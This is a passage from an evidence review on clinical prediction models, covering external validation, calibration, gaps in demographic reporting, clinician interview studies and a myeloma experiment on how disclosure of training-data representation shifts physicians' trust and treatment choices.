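- Of 115 models in *Risk prediction models for enteral nutrition feeding intolerance in critically ill patients*, a 2025 overview of earlier reviews, 31% had an external validation.
- The share was 46% in *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer*, a 2026 review, but a few models received most of the attention. One of them, the Palliative Prognostic Index, had 16 external validation studies in ten countries.
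- *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, a 2025 review, covers 103 models for women who had diabetes in pregnancy and their children. Twelve had an external validation, but nine of those tests used patients from the same centre at a different time. No independent researchers had tested any of the models.

These rates describe published models, many of which no hospital uses, so they don't measure how often the models clinicians use have not been tested.

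Rockenschaub and colleagues found that AUC fell by an average of 0.037 when researchers tested intensive-care models elsewhere. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies, and individual results ranged from a rise of 0.140 to a fall of 0.391. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review of models for intensive care, reports typical falls of nearly 0.05 to 0.1. A clinician who knows only the developer's AUC can therefore expect a lower AUC at her hospital but can't estimate it by subtracting a standard amount. The intensive-care evidence is also narrow, since 83% of the validated studies used one or both of two public American datasets.

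A model's AUC can be lower at a new hospital even if the model has not become worse at its task, because any model finds it harder to rank patients who resemble each other more closely. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new patients. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the median was 0.68, so about a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike.

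A model's calibration usually varies more from place to place than its discrimination. One model of death from covid-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, had an average AUC of 0.77. Researchers estimated that in a new place its AUC would probably be between 0.63 and 0.87, and the number of deaths would probably be between 0.23 and 1.89 times the number predicted. A doctor at a new hospital could therefore trust the model to some extent to rank patients by risk, but she would have little idea whether a stated risk of 20% was far too high or far too low.

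### What developers leave out about their patients

Clinicians often cannot find out whether a training or validation cohort included patients like theirs, because nobody has published its make-up. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared in the United States up to 2023. Public documents reported participants' demographics for 4.5% of the devices and study sites' locations for 18.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the summaries of 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found that 43.5% reported sex and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. These demographic figures are higher, but the two studies may have counted differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that reporting improved.

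Journal articles report patients' sex more often than their race or ethnicity. Of 118 cancer studies in *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, 58% reported patients' sex, 51% their age and 5% their race. Of the AI studies published in leading eye journals between 2020 and 2023, 58.6% reported sex or gender and 35.8% reported race, ethnicity or ancestry, according to *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a 2026 review of radiology products, argues that such omissions prevent researchers from even starting to test for bias.

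Most of this evidence concerns imaging products, not models that predict risk from health records. None of these reviews covered kidney disease, frailty or other medical characteristics that may matter more to a model's accuracy than sex or race. Reporting standards and legal duties can require more disclosure, but for now a doctor can't infer from missing figures whether a model is good or bad.

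### Why a test at the clinician's own hospital is more informative

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients measures the combined effect of everything that differs from the place where developers built the model. It does not need to know whether the cause is older patients, another brand of laboratory equipment or a different habit of ordering blood tests. In one odd example from Van Calster and colleagues, the recorded use of hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across 40 clinicians who examined women with ovarian tumours, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that used this variable would receive different information about the same woman depending on who examined her.

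Staff can also use local results to set the alert threshold. In the 2026 study of Epic's second version, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta caught the same share with a threshold of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to do its own validation of the model, and note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so.

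When no local results exist, tests at several similar hospitals are the next best guide. The range of their results matters as much as the average, since it shows how inaccurate the model could be at a new hospital. For a small community hospital, a good result from another community hospital is stronger evidence than one from a university hospital that treats many complex cases.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends running a model silently on current patients before its predictions can influence care. Once clinicians act on the predictions, they can change the outcomes used to test the model. If nurses respond to a high score and prevent a deterioration, the prediction looks wrong even though it was useful.

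Local validation has limits too. A common rule of thumb is that it needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. At the district hospital, where 2.5% of patients deteriorate, that means 4,000 to 8,000 patients in total, and a separate result for people over 85 would require far more. The results also go out of date, as EuroSCORE's did, so the hospital has to repeat the validation.

A validation result for a whole hospital may not apply to every ward. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95% of clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis in a hospital's emergency department but only 38% in its intensive care unit. Some of that gap may reflect the number of patients in each service, since smaller samples produce fewer significant results. Still, standard markers of infection did not distinguish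 patients with sepsis from others in some services.

### What remains uncertain for one patient

Excellent validation results still leave an individual's risk uncertain, because equally good models can give the same person different risks. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* by training 59,400 models to estimate the chance of cancer for each of 100 women with an ovarian tumour. The models differed in choices that developers routinely make, such as which type of algorithm to use, how to handle missing values, how to define tumour size and which hospital's cohort to train on.

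The models had an average AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but they often gave the same woman very different risks. Even with 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of a woman's risk estimates spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points in one case. When the researchers kept every choice fixed and varied only the random sample of training patients, the average span was 4 points. A large training cohort therefore removes only the smaller part of the uncertainty. At the usual decision threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of models would have led to a different decision from the majority.

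These spans may differ in size for other conditions. Cancer was common among these women (37%), which widens the range of estimates, and the larger training cohorts were synthetic, generated from about 1,000 real patients. On the other hand, all the models used the same six predictors, and real developers would also have chosen different predictors.

Because decisions based on prediction models can still benefit patients on average, Barreñada and colleagues do not conclude that hospitals should stop using the models. But their result shows a limit on what the 88-year-old woman's doctor can learn from disclosure. The doctor can learn from a local validation that about 10 in every 100 patients with a score of 20% deteriorate at her hospital, but not whether another model with equally good results would have put this woman's risk much higher or lower.

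## What do clinicians say they want to know?

Most studies of what clinicians want to know about a prediction model are small interview studies. Clinicians repeatedly ask who the training patients were and how well the model performs on patients like their own. In *"Hello AI"* (2019), Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists as they tried out an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. Besides reasons for individual results, the pathologists wanted to know, before they started, the assistant's strengths and limitations and what its developers had designed it to do.

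For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) asked eight clinicians from Dutch specialist and university hospitals, and eight AI experts who develop or introduce models in health care, what clinicians want to know. After an open discussion, each participant read about one model in three formats. The first was a Model Card, which developers write mainly for each other. The second was Model Facts, a summary for clinicians. The third followed TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting models in journal articles. No participant group found any of the three sufficient on its own.

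### The patients behind the model

The Dutch clinicians wanted to compare their own patient with the training cohort. They asked where the data came from, how many patients there were and whom the developers had left out. One gave the example of a model that does not apply in pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30, a limit that a busy doctor easily forgets. Another, reading about a cancer model, asked whether it would suit a patient at stage N2 if everyone in the training cohort had been at N1, an earlier stage of spread to the lymph nodes. The TRIPOD+AI version described the cohort's make-up, but the clinicians found the language too technical and suggested a table or graph instead.

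Heart specialists asked more specific questions about a model in their own field. *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews with 14 physicians, 6 nurse coordinators and 18 patients about a planned calculator that would predict survival after surgeons implant a left ventricular assist device, a pump that supports a failing heart. One physician pointed out that the available registries contain only patients whom a hospital had already judged suitable for a pump, so they could not show what happens to a patient who does not get one. Another would accept data only on the newest pump. The same physician said that one-year survival at their own centre had risen from 75% to above 90% after the team changed how it managed patients, and doubted that national data would reflect this.

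Clinicians also asked for the size of the training cohort, sometimes to judge how good the model was, although size is a weak guide to quality. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, did badly in Michigan despite its very large cohort. One of the Dutch participants wanted the number of patients for this purpose. *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools* (Khan, Bolas and Mahmud, 2025) reports a similar comment from one of 22 clinicians, 15 of them liver specialists. They were discussing the VOCAL-Penn score, which estimates the risk of death and worsening liver disease after surgery in people with cirrhosis. The participant said that the number of patients behind the score had won over many colleagues.

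Another clinician in the VOCAL-Penn study wanted validation studies that included more women. The score's developers had used records from the US Veterans Affairs health system, which treats few women.

### Evidence that the model works

Several of the Dutch clinicians found the AUC hard to use. One said a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be poor if it struck the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for the question at hand. Participants suggested reporting false positives and false negatives, which doctors know from their training, at the thresholds where they make treatment decisions. They also wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on. These requests are sensible given how much sepsis Epic's current model missed in young patients despite a high AUC. But Mingels records no request for information about model calibration.

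Physicians disagree on how accurate a model must be. Among those who discussed the heart-pump calculator, some would accept about 70% and others wanted more than 90%. They also had different measures in mind. One spoke of the AUC, while another wanted the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome. Some wanted higher accuracy for deciding whether to implant the pump than for managing complications afterwards. A label that only called a model "accurate" would therefore mean different things to different readers.

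External validation was a common source of confidence. One user of the VOCAL-Penn score felt more confident after seeing it validated in other health systems, and another trusted it because it was more accurate than an older score from the Mayo Clinic. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues interviewed 11 cardiologists and cardiology trainees and 20 patients about ARGUS, a model that uses routine health records to rule out coronary disease in people with chest complaints. Ten of the 11 clinicians named validity as a condition for trusting its results. One wanted proof that patients do better when doctors use the model, which is a higher standard than accurate prediction.

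Clinicians may accept too little evidence. One physician who treats patients with heart pumps said that good results in, say, 100 patients would matter more than knowing how the calculator worked. If only 20 of those patients died, the estimate of the calculator's performance would be very imprecise.

The VOCAL-Penn interviews can't show how much external validation contributed to the score's success. More than 15,000 people use the score each year, and 18 of the 22 participants already knew it. Khan and colleagues did not study a well-validated score that nobody uses for comparison, so validation may have persuaded these clinicians or only justified a choice they had made for other reasons. Participants also valued the score's speed. One said it became "incredibly useful" if it took less than a minute with a patient in the room.

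### Colleagues, experience and explanations

Many clinicians would rely on others to check a model's methods. *Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* (2022) reports interviews with 46 clinicians, administrators, model developers and technical staff at an American academic medical centre. Designers showed them a draft information label and revised it as the interviews went on. The label described a hypothetical model that predicted serious illness from hepatitis C, to help decide who should get costly treatment. Clinicians wanted to know whether the model had been validated on their own patients or very similar ones. But clinicians and administrators said they might not have time to assess the statistical methods. They checked the label for who had developed the model and who else used it, and treated peer review or adoption by a well-known institution as evidence that someone competent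 had evaluated it.

Judging a model by how many institutions use it works only if those institutions evaluated it. A doctor who did this would have wrongly trusted Epic's first sepsis model, which had many users. Adoption can also lead to more adoption. Five of the 11 clinicians who discussed ARGUS said that colleagues' trust in the model or use of it mattered to them, and Drogt and colleagues note the paradox that someone has to use a model before others can follow.

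Three of the 11 mentioned their own experience with a model as a reason to trust it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) found that experience produced trust without any validation results. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed Danish psychologists, five of the nine people who screen patients for an online therapy clinic. The psychologists tried out a model that uses questionnaire answers to predict which of four conditions, such as depression or panic disorder, a patient should be treated for. The screen showed how certain the model was and which answers counted for and against its prediction.

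All five participants came to trust the model to some extent as they worked through four invented patients, largely because its reasoning and conclusions resembled their own. One said they trusted it more because it agreed with them, then wondered whether both might be wrong. This worry was justified because the developers had trained the model on treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists, so it was likely to agree with them whether or not those choices were best for patients. The researchers gave the participants no data on the model's validity, and the participants wanted to see some before using it in future. One of them still thought the model would improve on the current system, while admitting that they didn't know how valid it was.

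Clinicians disagree about whether they need explanations. One heart-pump physician would find it hard to abandon a planned implant because of an unfavorable calculator result without seeing which variables were responsible. Others did not mind an opaque model as long as its results in a suitable group of patients had been published. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues conclude that their participants cared more about where the data came from than about how the algorithm worked.

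By contrast, *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging* reports that most of the 19 clinicians who answered a questionnaire ranked explainability as the most important factor in trustworthiness, ahead of large datasets for training and validation. The difference may be because doctors who read scans want to see what a model responded to in an image, or because the questionnaire asked people to rank factors instead of letting them talk. Both samples are too small to show what clinicians in general prefer.

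Giving priority to explanations carries a risk. Different methods can explain the same prediction differently, and a doctor who sees only one explanation would not know that another method might have given a different one. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study in Australian critical care, examined how clinicians respond to these discrepancies.

### From asking for information to using it

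Most participants in these studies were imagining how they would judge a model, and few had used the one under discussion to care for a patient. The most informative exception is *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022), which reports interviews with nurses and prescribers whose wards had CONCERN, a model that predicts patient deterioration.

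| Study | Clinicians and staff | Contact with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mingels | 8 | Read three descriptions of a model |
| *Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* | 46 | Saw a draft label for a hypothetical model |
| Kostick-Quenet and colleagues | 20 | None, as the calculator was in early development |
| Drogt and colleagues | 11 | Heard an explanation of the model |
| Kelly and colleagues | 5 | Tried it on four invented patients |
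| Khan and colleagues | 22 | Saw a demonstration; 9 were regular users |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 17 | Had it on their wards for one to six months |

CONCERN estimates risk from patterns in nurses' documentation, such as how often they record vital signs and what they write in their notes. It shows a green, yellow or red circle beside each patient's name. Clicking the circle opens a page with the factors behind the prediction and links to information about the model's development.

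None of the 17 clinicians asked for an accuracy figure unprompted, but when the interviewer raised the idea, they said one would be helpful. They mostly judged the model by whether its colour matched their own impression of the patient. One nurse said that a green circle for a patient she was worried about could reduce her trust in the model. Schwartz and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which clinicians discussing simulated systems asked for a certainty score with each prediction. They suggest that in real care, clinicians may instead judge a model against their own impressions.

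Agreement with a clinician's impression is a poor test of a model meant to detect trouble before anyone notices it. A red circle for a patient who looks well may be a false alarm, but it may also be the model's most useful kind of warning. A nurse who loses trust in the model whenever its prediction differs from her impression will tend to ignore such warnings.

The ward clinicians had some interest in training data. One physician said that a model trained only on intensive-care patients should be used only in intensive care. A nurse doubted that the number of nursing notes could predict deterioration, because she wrote one note per shift whatever happened. Published evidence and stories both mattered to some participants. One physician said that hearing how a colleague had caught a deteriorating patient in time would be very persuasive.

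The study has weaknesses that could have affected these answers. Fourteen of the 17 participants came from one hospital, and they knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team. The model was introduced during the covid-19 pandemic, which limited clinicians' training, and some participants understood the model poorly. Participants might have asked about accuracy more often if they had known more about the model or relied on it more.

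The Dutch clinicians expected that much of the information they asked for would go unread. They thought colleagues would skip disclaimers or forget them, and one said people would not look at references much because they have little time. They disagreed about pop-up warnings, and some feared these would add to the alerts that doctors already dismiss. Some AI experts proposed blocking predictions for patients outside a model's intended group. One clinician objected that some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests, and that a doctor should make that judgement.

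Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best, but they also wanted the details about the training cohort that the longer TRIPOD+AI version contained. Mingels therefore recommends showing a short summary first, with more detail on demand. This would save space on the screen, but the interviews give no evidence that clinicians would open the extra detail. All participants saw the formats in the same order, which may have influenced their preferences.

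Clinicians who agree to be interviewed are probably more interested in such information than most of their colleagues. Of the 26 clinicians invited to the Dutch study, 18 declined, and those who took part often described themselves as intrigued by AI. Eight of the 18 declined for lack of time, and clinicians that busy may also lack the time to read a model label.

Some of the same researchers later reanalysed the 16 interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026). They criticised the original study's assumption that more and better information would ensure safe use. They call this the deficit model, the belief that people mistrust a technology because they lack knowledge about it. In their reading, clinicians were less interested in technical transparency than in guidance on what to do with a result. The reanalysis uses the same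 interviews, so it does not add an independent sample.

Users may also fail to mention facts that matter to patients. In the hepatitis C study, fairness was not among the main priorities of the first 46 people interviewed. The researchers then consulted ten experts on prediction models, clinical care and health equity, who added two items to the label: the model's purpose and its relation to existing inequalities in care. A hospital could use the same predictions to bring people into treatment or to limit access to an expensive drug, and the validation results would be the same in both cases.

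Disclosure may also have little effect on people who have already made up their minds about algorithms. A minority of participants in the heart-pump study based their trust on personal beliefs, such as the view that algorithms cannot yet match a physician's expertise. Most others said they would adjust their trust to a model's accuracy and the relevance of its data. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues treat this as what participants intend to do, and call for experiments and observation to find out whether they do it.

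## What happens when physicians learn whether a model was trained on patients like theirs?

Most of the people interviewed about the heart-pump calculator expected to adjust their trust to how relevant a model's data were. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested whether physicians do this. They showed 32 physicians a model's predictions for 12 fictional cancer patients and asked them to choose a treatment for each. They then disclosed whether the model's training cohort included similar patients and how accurate the model had been in an external validation. Physicians rated the predictions as more reliable when the model had been trained on similar patients and less reliable when it had not, but they mostly kept the treatment they had already chosen.

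### Twelve versions of one patient

The patients had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. New treatments for it have appeared faster than researchers can compare them in randomised trials, and about 40% of patients would not have qualified for the trials that supported their treatment. An oncologist treating such a patient has to judge whether the trial's result still applies. A model trained on the records of ordinary patients might help, but its predictions may also contradict the trial's result.

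Every case described a 62-year-old man who needed his first treatment, either a "red pill" or a "blue pill". Hussain and colleagues invented the trial and the model's output so that nobody could fall back on opinions about real ones. In the trial, patients on red lived longer without their cancer getting worse, and side effects were similar for the two drugs. Four features of the patient changed from case to case, and each controlled one part of the evidence:

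- Fitness decided whether the trial applied. A man who was fully independent met its entry criteria, and a man who needed a lot of help at home did not.
- Chronic kidney disease decided representation. The training cohort included patients similar to the man without it, but none similar to the man with it.
- The genetic profile of the cancer decided the survival prediction. With a normal profile the model agreed with the trial that red prolonged survival, and with a high-risk profile it predicted no benefit from red.
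- Chronic lung disease decided whether the model predicted worse side effects with one of the pills.

These features can combine in 16 ways. To shorten the study, the researchers left out the four in which the trial applied to the patient but the training cohort included nobody like him.

In each of the remaining 12 cases, participants saw the trial's results, then the model's predictions, and then how the model had been trained and validated. In three cases they also saw whether the model could reproduce the trial's result. At every stage they chose a pill and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Once they had seen the predictions, they also rated how reliable the predictions were for that patient, which can show whether their trust was specific to the patient.

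The tool displayed survival curves and side-effect rates without recommending either pill. The researchers chose this format because earlier work had found that recommendations bias users more than descriptive information does.

### What the disclosure contained

The disclosure was just over 100 words long. The paper reproduces the version for Patient B, which begins "Patient B is well represented in the model training data." Physicians then read that similar patients in the training data were equally likely to have received red or blue. This matters because if doctors had mostly given blue to healthier patients, a model comparing the two drugs could attribute the effects of those patients' better health to blue.

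The rest was about accuracy. The developers had trained a survival model for each pill, and both models had a concordance index of 0.91 on external data from several institutions. The models of side effects had an average AUC of 0.92. A note explained that 1.0 is the maximum and that random predictions would give 0.5. When the patient had kidney disease, physicians learned instead that the developers had not trained the model on patients like him.

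A concordance index of 0.91 is far above what real myeloma models achieve. *Machine learning risk stratification strategy for multiple myeloma* (Mosquera Orgueira, Gonzalez Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 7,702 patients and tested on 3,771 from another trial. That model's index was 0.667 for overall survival and 0.627 for survival without progression, the outcome that physicians saw in the experiment. A model with genomic data, described in *Genomic Classification and Individualized Prognosis in Multiple Myeloma*, reached 0.726 for overall survival. The experiment's lead researcher also helped build a real model, described in *Joint AI-driven event prediction and longitudinal modeling* (Hussain, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). Its index was 0.67 for survival without progression and between 0.59 and 0.85 for the four side effects it could predict.

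The experiment therefore shows how physicians react to facts about an exceptionally accurate model. They might have been less impressed by an index of 0.67, even though that would be a good result for this disease.

Even a true index of 0.91 would not have shown which pill was better for the patient, because each survival model ranked only patients who took the same drug. If the model for blue overestimated everyone's survival by six months, its index would still be 0.91, but blue would look six months better than it was. Calibration figures could have revealed such an error, but the disclosure for Patient B included none.

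### Perceived reliability before and after disclosure

The table gives physicians' average rating of the predictions' reliability just before and just after they read about the model's training and validation. In the column on side effects, "similar" means the model agreed with the trial.

| Case | Trial applied to patient | Similar patients in training cohort | Survival benefit from red, according to the model | Side effects, according to the model | Before | After | Change |
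|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Similar | 7.25 | 7.44 | +0.19 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worse with red | 5.88 | 6.69 | +0.81 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Similar | 5.88 | 6.59 | +0.71 |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | Worse with red | 6.03 | 6.59 | +0.56 |
| E | No | Yes | Yes | Similar | 6.00 | 6.78 | +0.78 |
| F | No | Yes | Yes | Worse with red | 5.75 | 6.50 | +0.75 |
| G | No | Yes | No | Similar | 5.66 | 6.53 | +0.87 |
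| H | No | Yes | No | Worse with red | 5.91 | 6.97 | +1.06 |
| I | No | No | Yes | Similar | 5.97 | 4.41 | −1.56 |
| J | No | No | Yes | Worse with blue | 5.97 | 4.47 | −1.50 |
| K | No | No | No | Similar | 5.59 | 4.75 | −0.84 |
| L | No | No | No | Worse with blue | 5.50 | 3.94 | −1.56 |

Perceived reliability rose in all eight cases where the patient was well represented, by an average of 0.7 points, and fell in all four cases where the patient was not, by an average of 1.4 points. Eight of the 12 changes remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons (the rises in cases B, C, E, G and H and the falls in I, J and L). The changes in D, F and K were significant only without the correction. The change in A was small enough to be due to chance. Ratings in that case were already high because the model agreed with a trial that applied to the patient.

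The abstract's summary that perceived reliability was consistently higher after disclosure is therefore true only of the well-represented patients. The average rating across all 12 cases changed by 0.02 points, so the effect appears only in the difference between the two groups of cases.

The patients in cases E and I differ only in kidney disease, and the model predicted the same pattern of results for both. Physicians' average rating of the predictions rose from 6.00 before disclosure to 6.78 afterwards for E, but fell from 5.97 to 4.41 for I. In a similar pair, G and K, the ratings differed by 0.07 before disclosure and 1.78 afterwards. Physicians could see from the start which patients had kidney disease, but until disclosure they had no way of knowing that the training cohort lacked such patients.

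The contrast also makes it unlikely that the physicians changed their answers merely because they were asked twice. That might explain a rise or a fall across all the cases, but it would hardly explain a rise in E and a fall in I.

Confidence in the treatment choice followed the same pattern. After disclosure, it rose by an average of 0.6 points in the eight well-represented cases and fell by an average of 1.2 in the other four. The largest rise was in case H, where the trial did not apply to the patient and the model predicted that red would cause more side effects than blue without longer survival. Confidence in that case went from 5.75 with the trial alone to 6.38 with the predictions and 7.56 after disclosure, when 31 of the 32 physicians chose blue. In case J, confidence dropped from 7.28 to 5.50 when physicians learned that the model had not been trained on similar patients, which was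 lower than before they saw the model's predictions.

### Physicians followed the predictions first

Physicians acted on the predictions before they knew anything about the model's quality. At each stage, the 32 participants each made one treatment decision per case, for a total of 384. They changed 154 of these decisions (40%) after seeing the predictions and 40 (10%) after the disclosure that followed.

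The predictions had the strongest effect when they contradicted the randomised trial. In cases C, D, G, H and K, the model predicted no survival benefit from red and no extra side effects from blue. After seeing this, physicians changed 113 of 160 decisions, abandoning the treatment that had done better in the trial, even though they rated the predictions' reliability in these cases at only 5.6 to 6.0 out of 10. One participant wrote that the model's results were "easy to throw out" when they disagreed with the trial, but physicians dismissed them in few of these decisions.

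*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Multiple Myeloma Management* (Lam, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, concluded that participants chose treatments from the model's estimates "even before assessing how the ML model was trained or validated". The design made this partly inevitable, because participants had to pick a pill at the second stage, before they could look up how the model was trained, and could not postpone the decision. They could still have stayed with the trial's result until someone vouched for the model, but in these five cases most did not.

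### Disclosure changed few treatment choices

When physicians learned that the model had been trained on patients like theirs, they changed 15 of 256 decisions (6%). Most of them had already followed the model, and good news about it gave them no reason to reconsider, so the low figure doesn't mean that disclosure failed. In cases C, D, G and H, where the model counted against red, a net six decisions moved to blue.

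The four cases with a poorly represented patient are a better test, because the disclosure gave physicians a reason to doubt predictions they had just used. They changed 25 of 128 decisions (20%). No single case showed a change large enough to survive the correction for multiple comparisons, although nine physicians switched in case L and six in case J. The effect also differed a great deal between the four cases, as the number of physicians choosing blue shows:

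| Case | Trial results only | With the model's predictions | After the warning about training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| J | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| K | 7 | 30 | 29 |
| L | 11 | 5 | 14 |

In case J, the model predicted longer survival with red, as the trial had found, and worse side effects with blue. Seven physicians switched to red. After the warning, six switched to blue, nearly restoring the original split. Physicians in this case seem to have discounted the model much as a cautious reader would.

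In case K, the patient needed a lot of help at home, so the trial did not apply to him, and he had kidney disease, so he was unlike anyone in the training cohort. With only the trial to go on, 25 physicians chose red and seven chose blue. The model then predicted no survival benefit from red, and 23 physicians switched to blue, for a total of 30. When physicians learned that the training cohort included no one like him, their average reliability rating fell from 5.59 to 4.75 and their confidence from 6.38 to 5.53. Yet only two of the 30 went back to red, and one other physician moved to blue, leaving 29 on blue. The final count was similar in case G, where 27 physicians chose blue after the model predicted the same pattern and they learned that the patient was well represented in the training cohort.

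Staying with blue may have been the right choice. Neither the trial nor the training cohort included patients like this man, and the experiment had no real outcomes to show which pill would have been better for him. Some physicians may also have preferred blue as the gentler drug for a frail patient once all the evidence looked doubtful. One interviewee called red the more aggressive treatment, and 22 of the 25 changes after the warnings were towards blue.

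But a preference for the gentler drug can't explain the whole result. If physicians had discarded the predictions in all four cases, their choices should have returned to roughly what they were with the trial alone. They more or less did in cases I, J and L, but in K, 29 physicians chose blue, compared with seven at the start. The prediction still affected what most of them would prescribe, even though they now considered it unreliable.

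Hussain and colleagues suggest that clinicians prioritize information about survival over other kinds, whether it comes from a trial or a model. This could explain why the prediction in case K was so persuasive at first, but not why the warning had so little effect afterwards, since the warning applied to the survival prediction as much as to anything else.

### How six physicians read the warning

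The researchers invited all participants to an interview, and six accepted. They thought aloud while working through case K and gave their choices and ratings again:

| Interviewee | Trial only | With predictions | After the warning | Reliability rating before and after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow | Red | Blue | Red | 7, then 8 |
| Resident | Red | Blue | Red | 6, then 3 |
| Resident | Red | Blue | Red | 5, then 3 |
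| Fellow | Blue | Blue | Blue | 9, then 9 |
| Resident | Red | Blue | Blue | 5, then 7 |
| Attending | Red | Blue | Red | 8, then 4 |

Residents are doctors in general hospital training, fellows are training in a specialty, and attendings have finished their training.

Three of the six lowered their rating after the warning, as one would expect. The attending had assumed the model was perfect until the warning appeared. One of the fellows, who had chosen blue throughout, kept a rating of 9 and called the warning a disclaimer and "not a big deal", because the model had performed well. The fellow also said the warning gave them more confidence because it was honest. A resident raised the rating from 5 to 7, reasoning that the model "still performed well" even though its training data were not representative.

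That reasoning is incomplete because a good average can hide poor performance in a subgroup. The resident would have needed a separate result for patients with kidney disease to be reassured about the man in case K. Another resident thought this difficulty was common because people notice that a model performed well, but medical training doesn't teach them to look for its specific weaknesses.

The fellow's remark about honesty suggests that a disclosure meant as a warning could also lead a reader to rate a prediction more highly. People may reasonably think better of developers who admit a limitation, but the admission doesn't make the predictions for this patient any more accurate.

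Four of the six interviewees went back to red after the warning, whereas only two of the 30 physicians who had chosen blue in the main experiment did so. Hussain and colleagues suggest that people may decide differently when a researcher is watching. The interviewers also asked participants to explain how they interpreted the model's data and why they chose each rating, which would have made the warning hard to skim. If that is the reason, physicians may respond more strongly when something makes them think about what they have read. Six volunteers are too few to establish this, and the researchers relied on written notes rather than recordings of the interviews.

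### When the model failed to reproduce the trial

In cases C, E and I, the researchers also described to physicians a test in which they used the model to compare the two pills in patients from ordinary medical records who resembled the trial's participants, then checked whether the result matched the trial's. This addresses a prescriber's question more directly than a concordance index does, because it tests the predicted difference between treatments.

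The test succeeded in case C. In cases E and I, all 32 physicians gave ratings for both a successful and a failed result.

| Case | Result of the test | Reliability before | Reliability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Successful | 6.59 | 7.09 |
| E | Successful | 6.78 | 7.28 |
| E | Failed | 6.78 | 5.06 |
| I | Successful | 4.41 | 4.94 |
| I | Failed | 4.41 | 3.91 |

Only the changes in case E were significant after correction. In that case, a failed test lowered perceived reliability by 1.7 points, more than three times as much as a successful test raised it. The rating after a failed test was lower than the 6.00 physicians had given before they knew anything about training or validation, even though they had since learned that the patient was well represented and the concordance index was 0.91.

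Physicians had good reason to react more to a failed test than to a successful one. The man in case E was too frail for the trial, so reproducing the trial's result shows only that a model works for fitter patients, whereas failing to reproduce it reveals a fault that may affect everyone. In case I, a successful test raised the rating to 4.94, still a full point below its level before the warning about the training cohort. This was also reasonable, because success among the kind of patients in the trial does not show that the model works for a frail man with kidney disease.

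Treatment choices hardly changed. In case E, 27 physicians chose red before the test, 27 after a success and 26 after a failure. The trial and the model both supported red, so a physician who lost faith in the model still had the trial as a reason to choose it. The researchers did not show a failed test in any case where physicians had abandoned the trial's treatment because of the model, although a failure could have affected choices most in those cases.

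The ratings are also hard to interpret because some physicians may not have understood the test. When the researchers asked physicians to describe the procedure in their own words, some were unsure or described it incorrectly. These physicians could have reacted to the word "failed" without knowing what the model had failed to do. The researchers did not similarly check whether participants understood the concordance index or the statement about representation.

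### Representation and accuracy in one message

Physicians read about representation and external validation on the same screen, so either could explain the rise of 0.7 points for well-represented patients. The fall of 1.4 points for poorly represented patients must come from the warning about the training cohort if the accuracy figures in those cases were as good as Patient B's. The paper does not reproduce the wording for a poorly represented patient, but the interviewees who said that the model in case K "had good performance" or "still performed well" had evidently seen good figures there too.

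It appears that no physician read that the model had performed poorly in an external validation. The experiment shows that physicians respond to whether a training cohort included patients like theirs. Apart from the replication test, it provides no evidence on whether they would trust a model with a concordance index of 0.60 less than one with 0.91. Physicians who considered only representation would trust a poor model too much if it had been trained on many patients like theirs.

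At the end of the study, participants rated how much each part of the disclosure had affected their decisions or confidence. On average, they gave 6.6 out of 10 to the part about the training data and 5.7 to the part about modelling and validation. This is the only evidence that separates the effects of the two parts, and it suggests that representation influenced participants more. But people are often poor judges of what influenced them. Participants also gave the replication test 5.7, although its failure in case E changed their ratings more than anything else in the study. The validation figures may also have seemed less important because they did not vary.

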